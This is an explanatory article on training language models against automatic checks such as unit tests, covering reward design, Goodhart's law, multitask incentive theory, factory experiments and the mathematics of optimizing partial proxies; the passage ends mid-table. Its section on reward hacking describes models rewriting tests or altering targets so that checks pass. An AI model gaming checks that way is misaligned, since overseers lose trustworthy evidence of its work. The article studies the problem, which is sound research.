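# Optimizing the checkable portion of a task at the expense of the rest

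## What is the checkable part of a task, and why are models trained on it?

Many tasks that people give AI models have a part that a program can check without human help. A program can run code against tests, compare a numerical answer with the known one, or confirm that each step of a formal proof follows from the steps before it. The person who asked also cares about qualities that programs usually don't score, such as good design, relevance and sound judgment. Developers now train language models heavily on the checkable part. The other qualities may improve too, stay the same, or get worse.

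A developer might ask a coding model for a function that imports customer records from spreadsheet files into her company's database. She can write tests, which are small programs that call the function on prepared files and compare the results with what she expects. For example, a file with three rows should yield three records, a date in the European format should keep its day and month in the right order, and a file without an email column should produce an error message and leave the database unchanged.

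She also wants things that these tests don't check. A colleague should be able to read the function next year and change it safely. The function should use the project's existing date parser and report errors the way the rest of the code does. She may not need the function at all, because many databases have their own import command. In that case the best response is one line of advice, which would fail every test because there would be no function to call.

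A check is an automatic procedure that scores an output, such as the developer's test suite. Unchecked qualities are those that matter to her but that the check does not score, such as structure, fit with the codebase and the need for the function. A partial check covers only some of the qualities that matter in a task. She could add a program that flags duplicated code, which would check part of what she means by clear structure, but it is harder to imagine a program that decides whether she needed the function. The unchecked part can also be large. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) found that the maintainers of open-source projects would turn down roughly half of the AI-written code changes that had passed the tests.

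### How a check becomes a training signal

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses the result of a check as a training signal. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), an open recipe for post-training, the stage in which developers shape a model that has already learned to predict text. The established method at that stage was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers, a second neural network called the reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model then trains to score well with the reward model. *Tulu 3* kept the overall objective but replaced the reward model with a verification function, which gives a reward of 10 for a correct answer and 0 for any other. A penalty limits how far the model drifts from a reference version of itself.

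Most current RLVR systems, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025), use an algorithm called group relative policy optimization. The model writes several answers to the same question, and the check scores each one. The algorithm then compares each score with the average of the group:

advantage = (score − group average) / standard deviation of the group's scores

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The procedure repeats with new questions, and a limit on the size of each update keeps any single group from changing the model too much. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced the comparison with the group average to save memory and computation. The older method needed an additional network, about as large as the model itself, to estimate how good an answer ought to be. *DeepSeekMath* took its scores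 from a learned reward model. The Chinese company DeepSeek later combined the same algorithm with automatic checks in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), sampling 16 answers to each question.

Suppose the model writes four versions of the import function, and each version scores 1 if it passes all the tests and 0 otherwise.

| Version | What a reviewer would notice | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Short and clear, uses the existing date parser | 1 | +1 |
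| B | Contains a pasted second copy of the date parser | 1 | +1 |
| C | Well structured, but misreads one date format | 0 | −1 |
| D | Tangled, and loses rows | 0 | −1 |

The average score is 0.5 and every score is 0.5 away from it, so the standard deviation is also 0.5. Versions A and B therefore each get (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = +1. Training pushes the model equally towards both, although any reviewer would prefer A. It also pushes the model equally away from C and D, although C needs a one-line fix and D needs rewriting.

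In *DeepSeekMath*'s version of the method, every token (a word or fragment of a word) receives the advantage of the whole answer. Training therefore reinforces the pasted parser in version B as strongly as the lines that made the tests pass, and it discourages the good structure of version C as strongly as its misread date. If the model later improves until all four versions pass, each score equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that group, however much the versions differ in design.

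### Why developers prefer such rewards

The most obvious reason to train models on the checkable part of a task is that a program can score more answers than people can. DeepSeek trained an experimental model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, for 10,400 steps with 512 answers in each, or about 5.3 million scored answers. That is too many for people to grade, but a program can do it by comparing numbers or running tests. A deterministic check also gives the same answer the same score every time, while two human graders may disagree.

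A check is also hard to satisfy through style alone. A learned reward model may favour a confident tone or a longer answer, and a language model can learn to exploit such preferences during training. The DeepSeek team said it kept neural reward models out of its reasoning training because it had observed that they were susceptible to exploitation in large-scale reinforcement learning, and because retraining them would have required more computation. The team did use a learned reward for general helpfulness in the finished DeepSeek-R1, but only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer use could lead to the same problem. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) distinguishes preference tuning, which trains a model against a learned judge, from RLVR, which trains it against a program.

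The results were also a strong reason to train models on the checkable part. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. The model was rewarded for correct answers and for following a simple rule about where to place its reasoning and answer. The reward did not measure readability, and the model's output was often hard to read, sometimes mixing English and Chinese in a single response.

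Developers also choose training tasks for how easily they can be checked. The *Tulu 3* developers chose mathematics and exact instruction following because these were relatively straightforward to verify, and they left more complex checks to future work. To use RLVR on other tasks, developers first have to find a check, and where a task has none, they can often manufacture one by restructuring the task.

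Software is the most familiar case. On an open-source project, someone describes a missing feature in ordinary language, a contributor writes the code and some tests, and the maintainers discuss both before accepting them. A developer can then turn the original request into an automatically checkable task by attaching the tests from the accepted contribution. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* warns that people wrote these materials for collaboration, often over long exchanges, so the description, the accepted code and the tests do not always match.

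An essay has no answer key, but a developer can require a citation after each claim, and a program can then try to check whether the cited passage supports the claim. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, list citation checks among the usual RLVR signals, along with unit tests and exact matches of mathematical answers. Such a check doesn't measure whether the writer chose the claims worth making or weighed them sensibly.

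Mathematicians usually write proofs in prose for other mathematicians to judge. A proof checker such as Lean or Isabelle requires a formal language, so a person or a model must first translate the theorem and its proof. The program can then check that every step is valid, but not that the formal statement expresses the theorem its author had in mind or that the proof explains anything.

Smaller adjustments serve the same purpose. DeepSeek told its model to put the final answer to a mathematics problem in a box, so that a simple rule could find it. Half of the 29,946 training prompts in *Tulu 3* were instructions paired with programs that checked whether the model had followed them. A program can fully check an instruction to write fewer than 200 words, but it has little basis for checking an instruction to write clearly.

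### Coverage and accuracy

A check can fall short in two independent ways. It can have low coverage, meaning it scores too few of the qualities that matter, or low accuracy, meaning it is too often wrong about the qualities it does score.

Tests can be inaccurate even about the part of the task they are meant to check. OpenAI explains that tests taken from an accepted contribution can be too strict because they were written to validate one specific change, not to define every acceptable solution. Suppose the import tests call the function by the name the original contributor chose, but the request never mentioned a name. A function with a different name would then fail, even if the import works.

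A test suite that accepts every function that imports the files correctly and rejects every function that doesn't would be perfectly accurate, but its coverage could still fail. It would give versions A and B in the table the same score, because the pasted parser doesn't change the records that reach the database.

Research on noisy checks deals with their accuracy. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a check by two error rates, the share of wrong answers it accepts and the share of correct answers it rejects, and derives corrections that account for both. A simple example shows the idea behind one of them. If a check accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of correct ones, a wrong answer scores 0.1 on average and a correct answer 0.8. Subtracting 0.1 and dividing by 0.7 restores the averages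 to 0 and 1. The corrected reward measures correctness accurately on average, but it contains no information about design.

Discussions of RLVR sometimes leave out coverage. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) presents the absence of reward-model error as the method's key advantage and names only one way it can fail, which is that a model finds incorrect solutions that pass the check. It omits the opposite inaccuracy, where the check rejects correct answers, and it omits the coverage problem, where an answer is correct but poor in every other respect. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the problem. It describes a reward as a compression of what people want, in which many different outputs get the same score. On this view, verifiable rewards are objective but narrow, and a checker that reads only the final answer can give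 a valid proof and a fabricated argument the same score.

Inaccurate checks and incomplete coverage need different fixes. Fifty more test files for the import function would make the suite more accurate but wouldn't increase its coverage. DeepSeek increased coverage to address the language mixing by adding a reward for the proportion of words in the target language. This made the output more readable but slightly reduced performance.

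### Honest passes and reward hacking

Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a small environment that makes it easy to recognise. The model receives an arithmetic puzzle, which asks it to combine given numbers to reach a target, and a file of code that tests its solution. It can solve the puzzle, but it can also change the target or rewrite the test so that it always reports success. Khalifa and colleagues count an attempt as hacking when the test passes but the arithmetic is wrong.

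Version B of the import function would not count as hacking under that definition, because it leaves the tests alone and handles the files correctly, but it is still poor work. When Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models directly on the test result, two learned to cheat and the other six got better at the puzzle. Developers hope for that kind of honest improvement, but it does not protect qualities the test doesn't check. Locking the test file and the puzzle's numbers and target would block both ways of cheating but would not prevent the pasted parser.

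Some definitions of reward hacking are broader. Wang and colleagues use the term whenever optimization shifts a model towards outputs that raise the measured reward and lower the true objective, which would include some honest passes. The narrower definition is more useful for partial checks, because a security hole and a missing criterion need different remedies.

Both failures are forms of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people rely on it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four variants. In the regressional variant, selecting for a proxy, or stand-in for the goal, also selects for the difference between the proxy and the goal. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. In the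 extremal variant, optimization reaches a region where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. In the causal variant, intervening on the proxy breaks its connection with the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example that informative answers may tend to be long, but making an answer longer does not make it informative. In the adversarial variant, another agent with its own goals causes the collapse. Rewriting a test is close to what Manheim and Garrabrant call metric manipulation, a causal effect in which someone sets the metric directly and changes nothing else. A partial check corresponds to what they call an "ignored additional cause", where the goal depends on several factors and the metric relates to only some of them. In their simple model, the goal equals the metric plus X plus random noise, where X is what the metric leaves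 out. If X behaves like the error people already expected, the result is a worse case of the regressional variant. If it does not, the result can be extremal.

### Gap, neglect and damage

A model can show a gap, neglect or damage in the qualities that the check doesn't measure. A gap means that outputs that pass the check are worse on those qualities than you would expect from their score. Neglect means that training on the check leaves those qualities unchanged, and damage means that it makes them worse than they were before.

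One claim about the effects of training implies little about another. Suppose that before training, 40% of a model's import functions pass the tests, and reviewers who do not know the test results rate their design at 5 out of 10. After training, 80% pass. If the design rating is still 5, the training neglected design, and if it has fallen to 4, the training damaged it. Even if the rating has risen to 6, a manager who reads 80% as a measure of overall quality will still expect better code than she gets. Damage to design does not show that the model has become less useful overall, because many users would accept slightly worse design for twice as many working functions.

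In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which optimizing the measure too far is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that the form depends on how often very large discrepancies between the measure and the goal occur. The distinction between neglect and damage is similar, but it applies only to the unchecked qualities rather than to the whole goal.

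The three claims need different evidence. To find a gap, a researcher needs a set of outputs that passed and a second measure of their quality, such as expert review. She does not need to know how the model learned to produce them. METR's study of code changes, for example, compared test results with maintainers' decisions. This comparison helps in interpreting test scores, but it cannot show whether training on tests made the models' code better or worse in other respects.

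Neglect and damage are claims about change, so the researcher must apply the second measure to the same model on the same tasks before and after training. The measure should be held out, meaning that no one has used it as a training reward. She should also look at all the outputs, not only those that pass. A trained model passes harder tasks than it did before, so its passing answers may look worse simply because the tasks are harder. A claim of neglect also requires a measure precise enough to detect a small decline, because a handful of reviewers who notice no difference could have missed one.

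A before-and-after comparison can mislead if something besides the reward changed in between. The alternative is to compare the trained model with a matched control, a copy of the same starting model that receives comparable training without the check as its reward. Tu and colleagues made such a comparison by counting the factual questions that three 14-billion-parameter models left unanswered. An ordinary model left 1,136, one trained with reinforcement learning for reasoning left 103, and one trained on worked examples of reasoning without reinforcement learning left 102. The shift towards answering everything therefore appeared without any reward from a check. Tu and colleagues add that reported gains from RLVR often mix real improvement with the effects of unequal numbers of attempts and of test questions that leaked into the training data. These distortions make progress look larger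 than it is, and similar ones could skew a careless comparison of unchecked qualities in either direction.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero reached correct answers but mixed languages in ways that readers found hard to follow, which shows a gap between the correctness of its answers and the readability of its text. DeepSeek traced the mixing to the starting model, which had learned from text in several languages, mainly English and Chinese. To show that training made the mixing worse, one would have to measure how often the starting model mixed languages on the same questions.

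## Why does rewarding measured work reduce unmeasured work?

Employers faced the problem of partly checkable work long before anyone trained a language model. A factory manager can more easily count the clocks a worker assembles than judge how carefully he assembles them. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) gives the standard economic account of what happens when pay depends only on the work an employer can measure.

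Holmstrom and Milgrom began with a dispute over whether schools should pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to drill the basic skills that appear in tests and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing, and some argued that a fixed salary would be better. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in South Carolina who was caught in 1989 passing test answers to her students, which would count as reward hacking. Their model explains why teachers would put less effort into untested skills even if every teacher were honest.

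### A teacher with two tasks

In the model, a principal wants work done, and an agent does it and chooses how much effort to put into each task. The principal cannot see effort directly and relies on signals such as test scores, which may be noisy. Some tasks produce no signal. The principal pays a fixed wage plus a bonus that rises with the signal. The agent weighs this pay against the burden of the effort and the risk that noise in the signal adds to the bonus.

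The cost of effort depends on all the tasks together, so work on one task can make another harder or easier. Economists call two tasks substitutes when effort on one raises the marginal cost of effort on the other (the cost of doing slightly more), and complements when it lowers that cost. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) uses these definitions to compare multi-task models with its own model of AI systems.

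The following numbers are an illustration and do not come from Holmstrom and Milgrom. A teacher puts effort a into tested skills and effort b into reasoning, which no test measures. Each unit of a earns a bonus s. Each unit of b earns no money, but it has a value of 1 to the teacher, because she cares whether her students can think. Her cost of effort is

cost = ½(a² + b²) + k × a × b

The number k describes how the tasks interact. They are substitutes if k is positive, perhaps because both take time from the same school day, and complements if k is negative, perhaps because students who read fluently are easier to teach to reason.

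The teacher increases each kind of effort until one more unit would cost her as much as it brings in. For tested skills this gives s = a + kb, and for reasoning it gives 1 = b + ka. Solving the two equations together gives

a = (s − k) / (1 − k²)

b = (1 − ks) / (1 − k²)

Effort can't be negative, so when the first formula gives a number below zero, a is 0 and b is 1.

| Bonus s | Substitutes (k = 0.5) | No interaction (k = 0) | Complements (k = −0.5) |
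|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | a = 0, b = 1 | a = 0, b = 1 | a = 0.67, b = 1.33 |
| 1 | a = 0.67, b = 0.67 | a = 1, b = 1 | a = 2, b = 2 |
| 2 | a = 2, b = 0 | a = 2, b = 1 | a = 3.33, b = 2.67 |

When the tasks are substitutes, raising the bonus from 0 to 1 to 2 reduces the teacher's effort on reasoning from 1 to 0.67 to 0, even though her total effort rises from 1 to 1.33 to 2. She values reasoning as much as before, but the extra work on tested skills makes each hour spent on reasoning harder for her.

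When the tasks are complements, raising the same bonus from 0 to 1 improves the teaching of reasoning from 1.33 to 2. When the tasks don't interact, the teaching of reasoning doesn't change. Depending on k, the bonus can reduce the teaching of reasoning, leave it unchanged or improve it, even though what the test measures and what the school pays for are the same in all three cases.

The result also depends on the teacher's own motivation. If she placed no value on reasoning and the tasks were substitutes, b would already be 0 without a bonus, so a bonus could not reduce it. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that economists can usually ignore such unpaid effort when a job has one task, but that it can matter a great deal when a job has several.

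### Why the best bonus can be small or zero

The school has to choose the bonus knowing how the teacher will respond. Suppose each unit of a is worth A to the school and each unit of b is worth B. The fixed part of the salary can divide the gains between school and teacher in any way, so the best bonus is the one that makes their combined gain largest. With the cost function above, Holmstrom and Milgrom's condition for it becomes

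best bonus = (A − kB) / (1 + rσ²(1 − k²))

Here r is the teacher's risk aversion and σ² is the amount of noise in the test scores. The formula applies as long as the teacher does some of both tasks.

Suppose the test has no noise, so the denominator is 1, and tested skills are worth 2 to the school. If reasoning is worth nothing to the school, the best bonus is 2, the full value of the tested skills. If reasoning is worth 2 and the tasks are substitutes with k = 0.5, the best bonus falls to 1. If reasoning is worth 3, the formula gives 0.5, which is too small to get this teacher to put any effort into tested skills, so the school might as well pay no bonus. If the tasks are instead complements with k = −0.5 and reasoning is worth 2, the best bonus is 3, which is more than the tested skills are worth by themselves.

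The formula treats accuracy and coverage separately. Noise in the test appears only in the denominator, where it reduces the bonus. The unmeasured task appears in the numerator, as kB, and remains there when the noise is zero. A school that replaced a noisy test with a perfectly accurate one would have reason to pay a larger bonus, but it would still have to limit the bonus to protect the work the test leaves out. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that the best incentive for a useful activity can be zero even when the principal can measure that activity perfectly.

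Holmstrom and Milgrom model a homeowner who hires a building contractor. The homeowner can measure whether the work finishes on time but can't measure courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice. The contractor must divide his attention between the two kinds of work, and he doesn't mind which he does. Up to some limit he is willing to work without a bonus, so with a fixed fee he will divide his attention as the homeowner asks. Any bonus for punctuality, however small, makes an hour spent on punctuality worth more to him than an hour spent on anything else, so all his attention goes there. Holmstrom and Milgrom also assume that a job done with no attention to the unmeasured qualities is worthless to the homeowner. The best contract therefore pays a fixed fee, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk.

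This proof relies on the strong assumptions that attention moves freely between the two tasks and that the unmeasured task is indispensable. When attention moves less freely, the teacher's best bonus is often smaller than the value of the measured work, but not always zero.

As evidence, Holmstrom and Milgrom pointed to the contracts that firms choose. Manufacturers pay workers by the piece relatively rarely, and when they do, they often watch quality closely. Fast-food companies pay the managers of their own restaurants no explicit bonus for sales or profit, while the franchisees who run nearly identical restaurants keep at least 90% of additional sales. The model can explain both patterns, but other theories might explain them too, and neither pattern shows a worker moving effort from one task to another.

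### Secret inspections in Chinese factories

In *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2013) looked directly for that shift in effort. They observed 126 regular employees at five firms in Fujian, in southeastern China, who packed clocks, alarms and GPS accessories or did simple assembly work. The factories inspected at most 5% of this output and didn't record who made each item, so workers could assume that careless work would never be traced to them.

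The researchers hired inspectors to secretly examine every worker's output and count the defects for each hour. After a baseline period, they sent a random half of the workers a letter offering a bonus for each unit above an hourly target. They sent the others a letter that only thanked them for their hard work. The groups swapped in the next period. The target was usually about one standard deviation above average output, and the bonus was roughly 40% of base pay.

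Some of the factories normally paid a flat hourly wage and others paid piece rates. The bonus had very different effects in the two groups, according to the averages Hong and colleagues report.

| Usual pay | Measure | Baseline | Thank-you letter | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat wage (64 workers) | Units per hour | 67.8 | 89.4 | 117.1 |
| Flat wage (64 workers) | Defect rate | 1.9% | 2.4% | 3.2% |
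| Piece rate (62 workers) | Units per hour | 568.1 | 575.5 | 594.7 |
| Piece rate (62 workers) | Defect rate | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

These averages mix different products and periods of different lengths, so the main analysis compares each worker with herself. In a revised version of the paper, Hong and colleagues (2015) estimate that, compared with the thank-you letter, the bonus raised flat-wage workers' output by 29.0% and their defect rate by 97.0%. For piece-rate workers, it raised output by 3.7%, with no statistically significant change in defects.

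The 97.0% figure probably exaggerates the effect. It comes from a regression on the logarithm of the defect rate. Zero has no logarithm, and about a quarter of the observations had no defects, so Hong and colleagues first added a tiny number to every rate. On the log scale, this makes an hour with one defect look far worse than an hour with none. They found that the size of the added number did not affect the result, but the raw increase from 2.4% to 3.2%, about a third, better reflects what a customer would notice.

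The thank-you letter makes the finding more convincing. It raised the output of flat-wage workers by about 21% over the baseline, with no detectable effect on their defect rate in the regression. Defects clearly increased only when workers had a financial reason to put speed first.

In the published version, Hong and colleagues (2018) report that the trade-off was statistically significant only under a flat wage, but this does not show that it was absent under piece rates. The 2013 estimate for piece-rate workers was an increase of 0.312 in the logarithm of the defect rate, with a standard error of 0.450. Two standard errors on either side gives a range of about −0.59 to 1.21, which includes the flat-wage estimate of 0.972. These workers made so few errors that even a doubling would have been hard to detect.

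A smaller effect would still fit the theory. If each further increase in speed takes more effort than the last, people who already earn by the piece have less scope to speed up, so a new bonus can divert little effort from quality. However, the experiment did not assign pay systems at random. The factories had chosen them to suit their main products, so something else about the piece-rate factories may explain part of the difference.

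### When quality also affects pay

Other studies have found weaker trade-offs or none. Hong and colleagues review this research and suggest that in most of these studies, workers knew that someone could see the quality of their work, even if it did not affect their pay. An earlier experiment in one of the same factories found no loss of quality from a bonus for quantity in jobs whose quality managers could observe. In experiments in Kenya and India, paying teachers for their students' performance improved the rewarded measures without harming the unrewarded ones. Teaching aimed at the rewarded measures may have also helped with the unrewarded ones, or the two may have competed too little for the harm to show.

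Heywood, Siebert and Wei (2013), in *The Consequences of a Piece Rate on Quantity and Quality*, tested what happens when pay depends partly on quality. They hired students in Shenzhen to type survey answers into a computer, and 59 completed the four-week job. They randomly assigned each student to a morning or an afternoon shift. Managers checked half of the morning workers each day and a tenth of the afternoon workers. For the first seven working days after training, everyone earned a fixed 50 yuan a day. After that, they earned 1.2 yuan for each questionnaire, less a fine for errors if a manager checked their work. The researchers already had a correct copy of the data, so a computer could find nearly every error, including those the managers missed.

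| Chance of a check | Errors, fixed pay | Errors, piece rate with fines | Words per day, fixed pay | Words per day, piece rate with fines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.54% | 3.69% | 14,200 | 15,900 |
| 50% | 3.54% | 3.37% | 11,300 | 12,200 |

Under fixed pay, the two shifts had the same error rate. Once errors could cost money, accuracy fell slightly among workers who were unlikely to be checked and improved slightly among those who were likely to be. Output rose in both groups. The changes in the two groups' error rates differed by 0.32 percentage points, which was statistically significant, but the increase in errors among the loosely checked workers was only marginally significant. Everyone who was closely checked worked in the morning, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of the checks from that of the time of day.

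The two experiments are compatible because they rewarded different things. In the factories, the bonus rewarded only quantity, and quality fell where the bonus strongly affected output. In Shenzhen, pay depended on both quantity and quality, and Heywood and colleagues conclude that employers need not fear piece rates if they combine them with enough monitoring. Typing suits this approach because accuracy is most of what an employer wants from it, and a second copy of the data reveals nearly every mistake. It would be much harder to detect and penalize a teacher's failure to encourage curiosity.

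### Which parts of the theory apply to a model in training?

Several researchers have applied this economics to AI. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares a reward function with an employment contract. People routinely fail to write contracts that cover everything they want, and the paper argues that designers of AI systems should expect and plan for the same failure in their reward functions. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory to AI agents, and argues that the structure of the performance measure is unusually transparent in that setting.

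The comparison works well for the reward, because a test suite covers part of a programmer's job just as an exam covers part of a teacher's. It works less well for the agent, because Holmstrom and Milgrom's worker gets tired, dislikes risk and chooses where to put his effort based on what it will earn, while nothing in RLVR requires a model to dislike effort. The good habits a model brings to RLVR, such as writing readable code, come from its earlier training and are the nearest equivalent to the teacher's unpaid interest in reasoning.

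The theory therefore leaves open whether k is positive or negative for a trained model, and the factory results can't settle it. If checked and unchecked qualities compete, they must compete for something that the model's outputs share. One candidate is length, since code for rare date formats leaves less room for an explanation when an answer has a word limit. Another is computing time, which a coding model can use either to rerun the tests or to search the project for an existing date parser. The third is probability, because training that makes some answers more likely must make others less likely, and unchecked qualities decline if the answers that become more likely are worse in those respects.

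## When does optimizing a partial check lower the other qualities?

Training a model to pass tests makes passing answers more likely, so design improves if passing answers were already better designed than failing ones, and declines if they were worse. A short calculation makes this relationship exact for training that keeps the model close to where it started. Theories of optimization without that limit predict worse outcomes, but their assumptions often don't hold in training.

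### Training that stays near the starting model

Penalties for drifting from the starting model, like the one in *Tulu 3*, usually measure the drift by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and positive when they differ. Training then tries to maximize

average check score − (1/λ) × KL divergence from the starting model

The number λ (lambda) sets how hard training pushes. When λ is close to zero, the penalty is so strong that the model hardly changes. Let p₀(y) be the starting model's probability of giving answer y, and let c(y) be that answer's check score. The best possible result is

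p(y) = p₀(y) × exp(λ × c(y)) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, gives a short proof. The quantity that training maximizes can be rewritten as

(1/λ) × (log Z − KL divergence from p)

Z doesn't depend on the trained model, and a KL divergence can't be negative, so a model does best by matching p exactly. Physicists call p the Boltzmann distribution.

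Now let q(y) be an unchecked quality, for example 1 if an answer is well designed and 0 if it isn't. After training, its average is

average of q = Σ p₀(y) × q(y) × exp(λ × c(y)) / Z

where the sum runs over all possible answers. A small increase in λ changes both the sum and Z, and the quotient rule gives

rate of change of the average = average of (q × c) − (average of q) × (average of c)

The right-hand side is the covariance of q and c. It is positive when well-designed answers tend to score higher than others and negative when they tend to score lower. The averages are over the model's answers at the current λ, so the rate can change as training raises λ.

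Suppose half of the starting model's answers pass and half are well designed, in the proportions below.

| Answer | Before training | At λ = ln 4 | As λ grows without limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes, good design | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| Passes, poor design | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| Fails, good design | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0 |
| Fails, poor design | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0 |
| Total with good design | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.40 |

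The covariance at the start is 0.20 − 0.50 × 0.50 = −0.05, so the share of well-designed answers starts to fall as soon as training begins. At λ = ln 4, a passing answer has four times its old weight relative to a failing one. The four weights become 0.8, 1.2, 0.3 and 0.2, and dividing each by their sum, 2.5, gives the middle column. The pass rate has risen from 50% to 80%, and the share of well-designed answers has fallen from 50% to 44%.

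If we swap 0.20 and 0.30 throughout the first column, so that passing and good design go together, the share of well-designed answers rises from 0.50 to 0.56 and then towards 0.60. If all four kinds of answer start at 0.25, the share stays at 0.50. Optimizing the same check can therefore worsen design, improve it or leave it unchanged, depending on how well designed the starting model's passing answers are compared with its failing ones. For code, the correlation between passing and good design could plausibly be positive or negative. Clear code may contain fewer mistakes, but a long list of special cases may pass more tests than a tidy general solution that misses one of them.

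Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove a closely related result in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* to explain why training on human preferences often makes models more likely to agree with a user's false belief. They show that the total change in any behaviour equals its covariance with exp(λ × score) in the starting model, divided by Z. Agreement therefore grows when agreeing answers are overrepresented among those with high scores. They suggest that if a unit test or proof checker favoured an undesirable behaviour in this way, the fault would lie in how the check was specified. But a partial check can lower other qualities without such a fault, since design would decline in the table's example even if every verdict were correct.

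Whether training on a check lowers another quality depends on how the two covary among answers to the same request, because training can't move probability from one request to another. For example, a model might tend to write correct, clean code for easy requests and broken, messy code for hard ones. Passing and good design would then be correlated across all requests. But within each request, the passing answers could still be the messier ones, and training would make design worse. A researcher who looked only at the overall correlation would wrongly expect design to improve.

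Selecting among answers has a similar effect, even without training. If someone asks the untrained model in the table for two answers and keeps a passing one whenever possible, she gets a passing answer 75% of the time and a well-designed one 45% of the time.

### Why a pass/fail check can push only so far

At every λ in the table, 40% of the passing answers are well designed, because the factor exp(λ) is the same for all of them. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) notes that as λ grows without limit, the ideal result maximizes the score among the answers the starting model can give. All passing answers tie for the highest score, so the trained model ends up as the starting model with its failing answers removed. Its average design can't fall below the average among the passing answers, which is 0.40 here.

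That average could be very low. If only 1% of the starting model's answers pass and all of those are tangled, the trained model will eventually write almost nothing but tangled code, even if 90% of the starting model's answers were well designed.

Optimizing a graded score can push the share of well-designed answers below the average among passing answers. Suppose a function earns 1 point for passing the tests and 2 for passing them at top speed. Half of the starting model's answers fail, and 40% of those are well designed. Another 49% pass at ordinary speed, and 60% of those are well designed. The remaining 1% pass at top speed, but their code is unreadable, so none of them are well designed. The overall share of well-designed answers starts at 49%, rises to 53% at λ = ln 4, falls to 20% at λ = ln 100 and then tends to zero. Training at first mostly replaces failing answers with ordinary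 passing ones, and later replaces the ordinary passing answers with the fast ones. Shapira and colleagues warn of such reversals, in which rare answers with very high scores come to dominate.

A length penalty turns a pass/fail score into a graded one. If the reward subtracts 0.001 for each word, a 200-word explanation lowers the score by 0.2 without helping the code pass. At λ = 10, the weight of passing answers with the explanation, relative to passing answers without it, falls to exp(−2), or about 14%, of its former value.

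Training may also produce kinds of answer that the starting model almost never gave. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes the exponential reweighting as an idealized form of reinforcement learning. Under it, a rare passing trick stays rare compared with other passing answers. A real training run uses a limited number of samples and adjusts one network that produces every answer, so a trick that passes a few times early could spread to many requests. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) assumes that the starting model already gives enough probability to high-scoring answers. When it doesn't, the quality of its few passing answers is a poor predictor of what training will produce.

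### Optimizing with limited resources

A word limit is a resource that all the qualities of an answer have to share. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model this kind of sharing in general terms. The world in their model has L attributes, and a person's utility (a number for how good the world is for her) rises with each of them. A cost function also rises with each attribute, and it determines which combinations the available resources allow. Every attribute has a minimum value.

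The person can't describe everything she values, so she gives a robot a proxy that depends on only J of the L attributes. The robot changes the world step by step within its resources. It eventually brings the proxy to its highest possible value, or raises it forever if there is none. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume nothing else about how the robot does this.

Their Theorem 1 applies when the proxy rises with each attribute it includes and the world settles into a final state. In that state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its lowest possible value. If one were higher, the robot could lower it a little and spend the freed resources on an attribute in the proxy. The proxy would then rise, so the state couldn't have been final.

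This doesn't yet mean that the person is worse off, because she also values the attributes that rose. Theorem 2 gives a condition under which she loses overall. For every level of utility, the set of states that the resources allow and that are worth at least that much to her, ignoring the floors, must be compact. Roughly, this means that nobody can keep moving in one direction forever without either running out of resources or falling below that level of utility. If the condition holds, optimizing any proxy that leaves out an attribute eventually pushes her utility down to any given level, however low, provided that the missing attribute's floor is low enough. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove the converse, that such losses are guaranteed for all these proxies only if the condition holds.

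### Why utility can rise before it falls

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of these four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Revenue is easy to measure, measuring engagement quality and diversity takes a lot of resources, and well-being is extremely hard to measure. The designers choose revenue and engagement quality as the proxy.

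With floors at zero, the maximum utility is 20, reached when all four attributes are 5. Fully optimizing the proxy sets revenue and engagement quality to about 7.07 each and the other two to zero, for a utility of 14.1. The rows below show one possible path to that point. As in the original example, the system starts with high diversity and well-being, but the starting values are illustrative.

| Revenue and engagement quality (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | Utility |
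|---|---|---|---|
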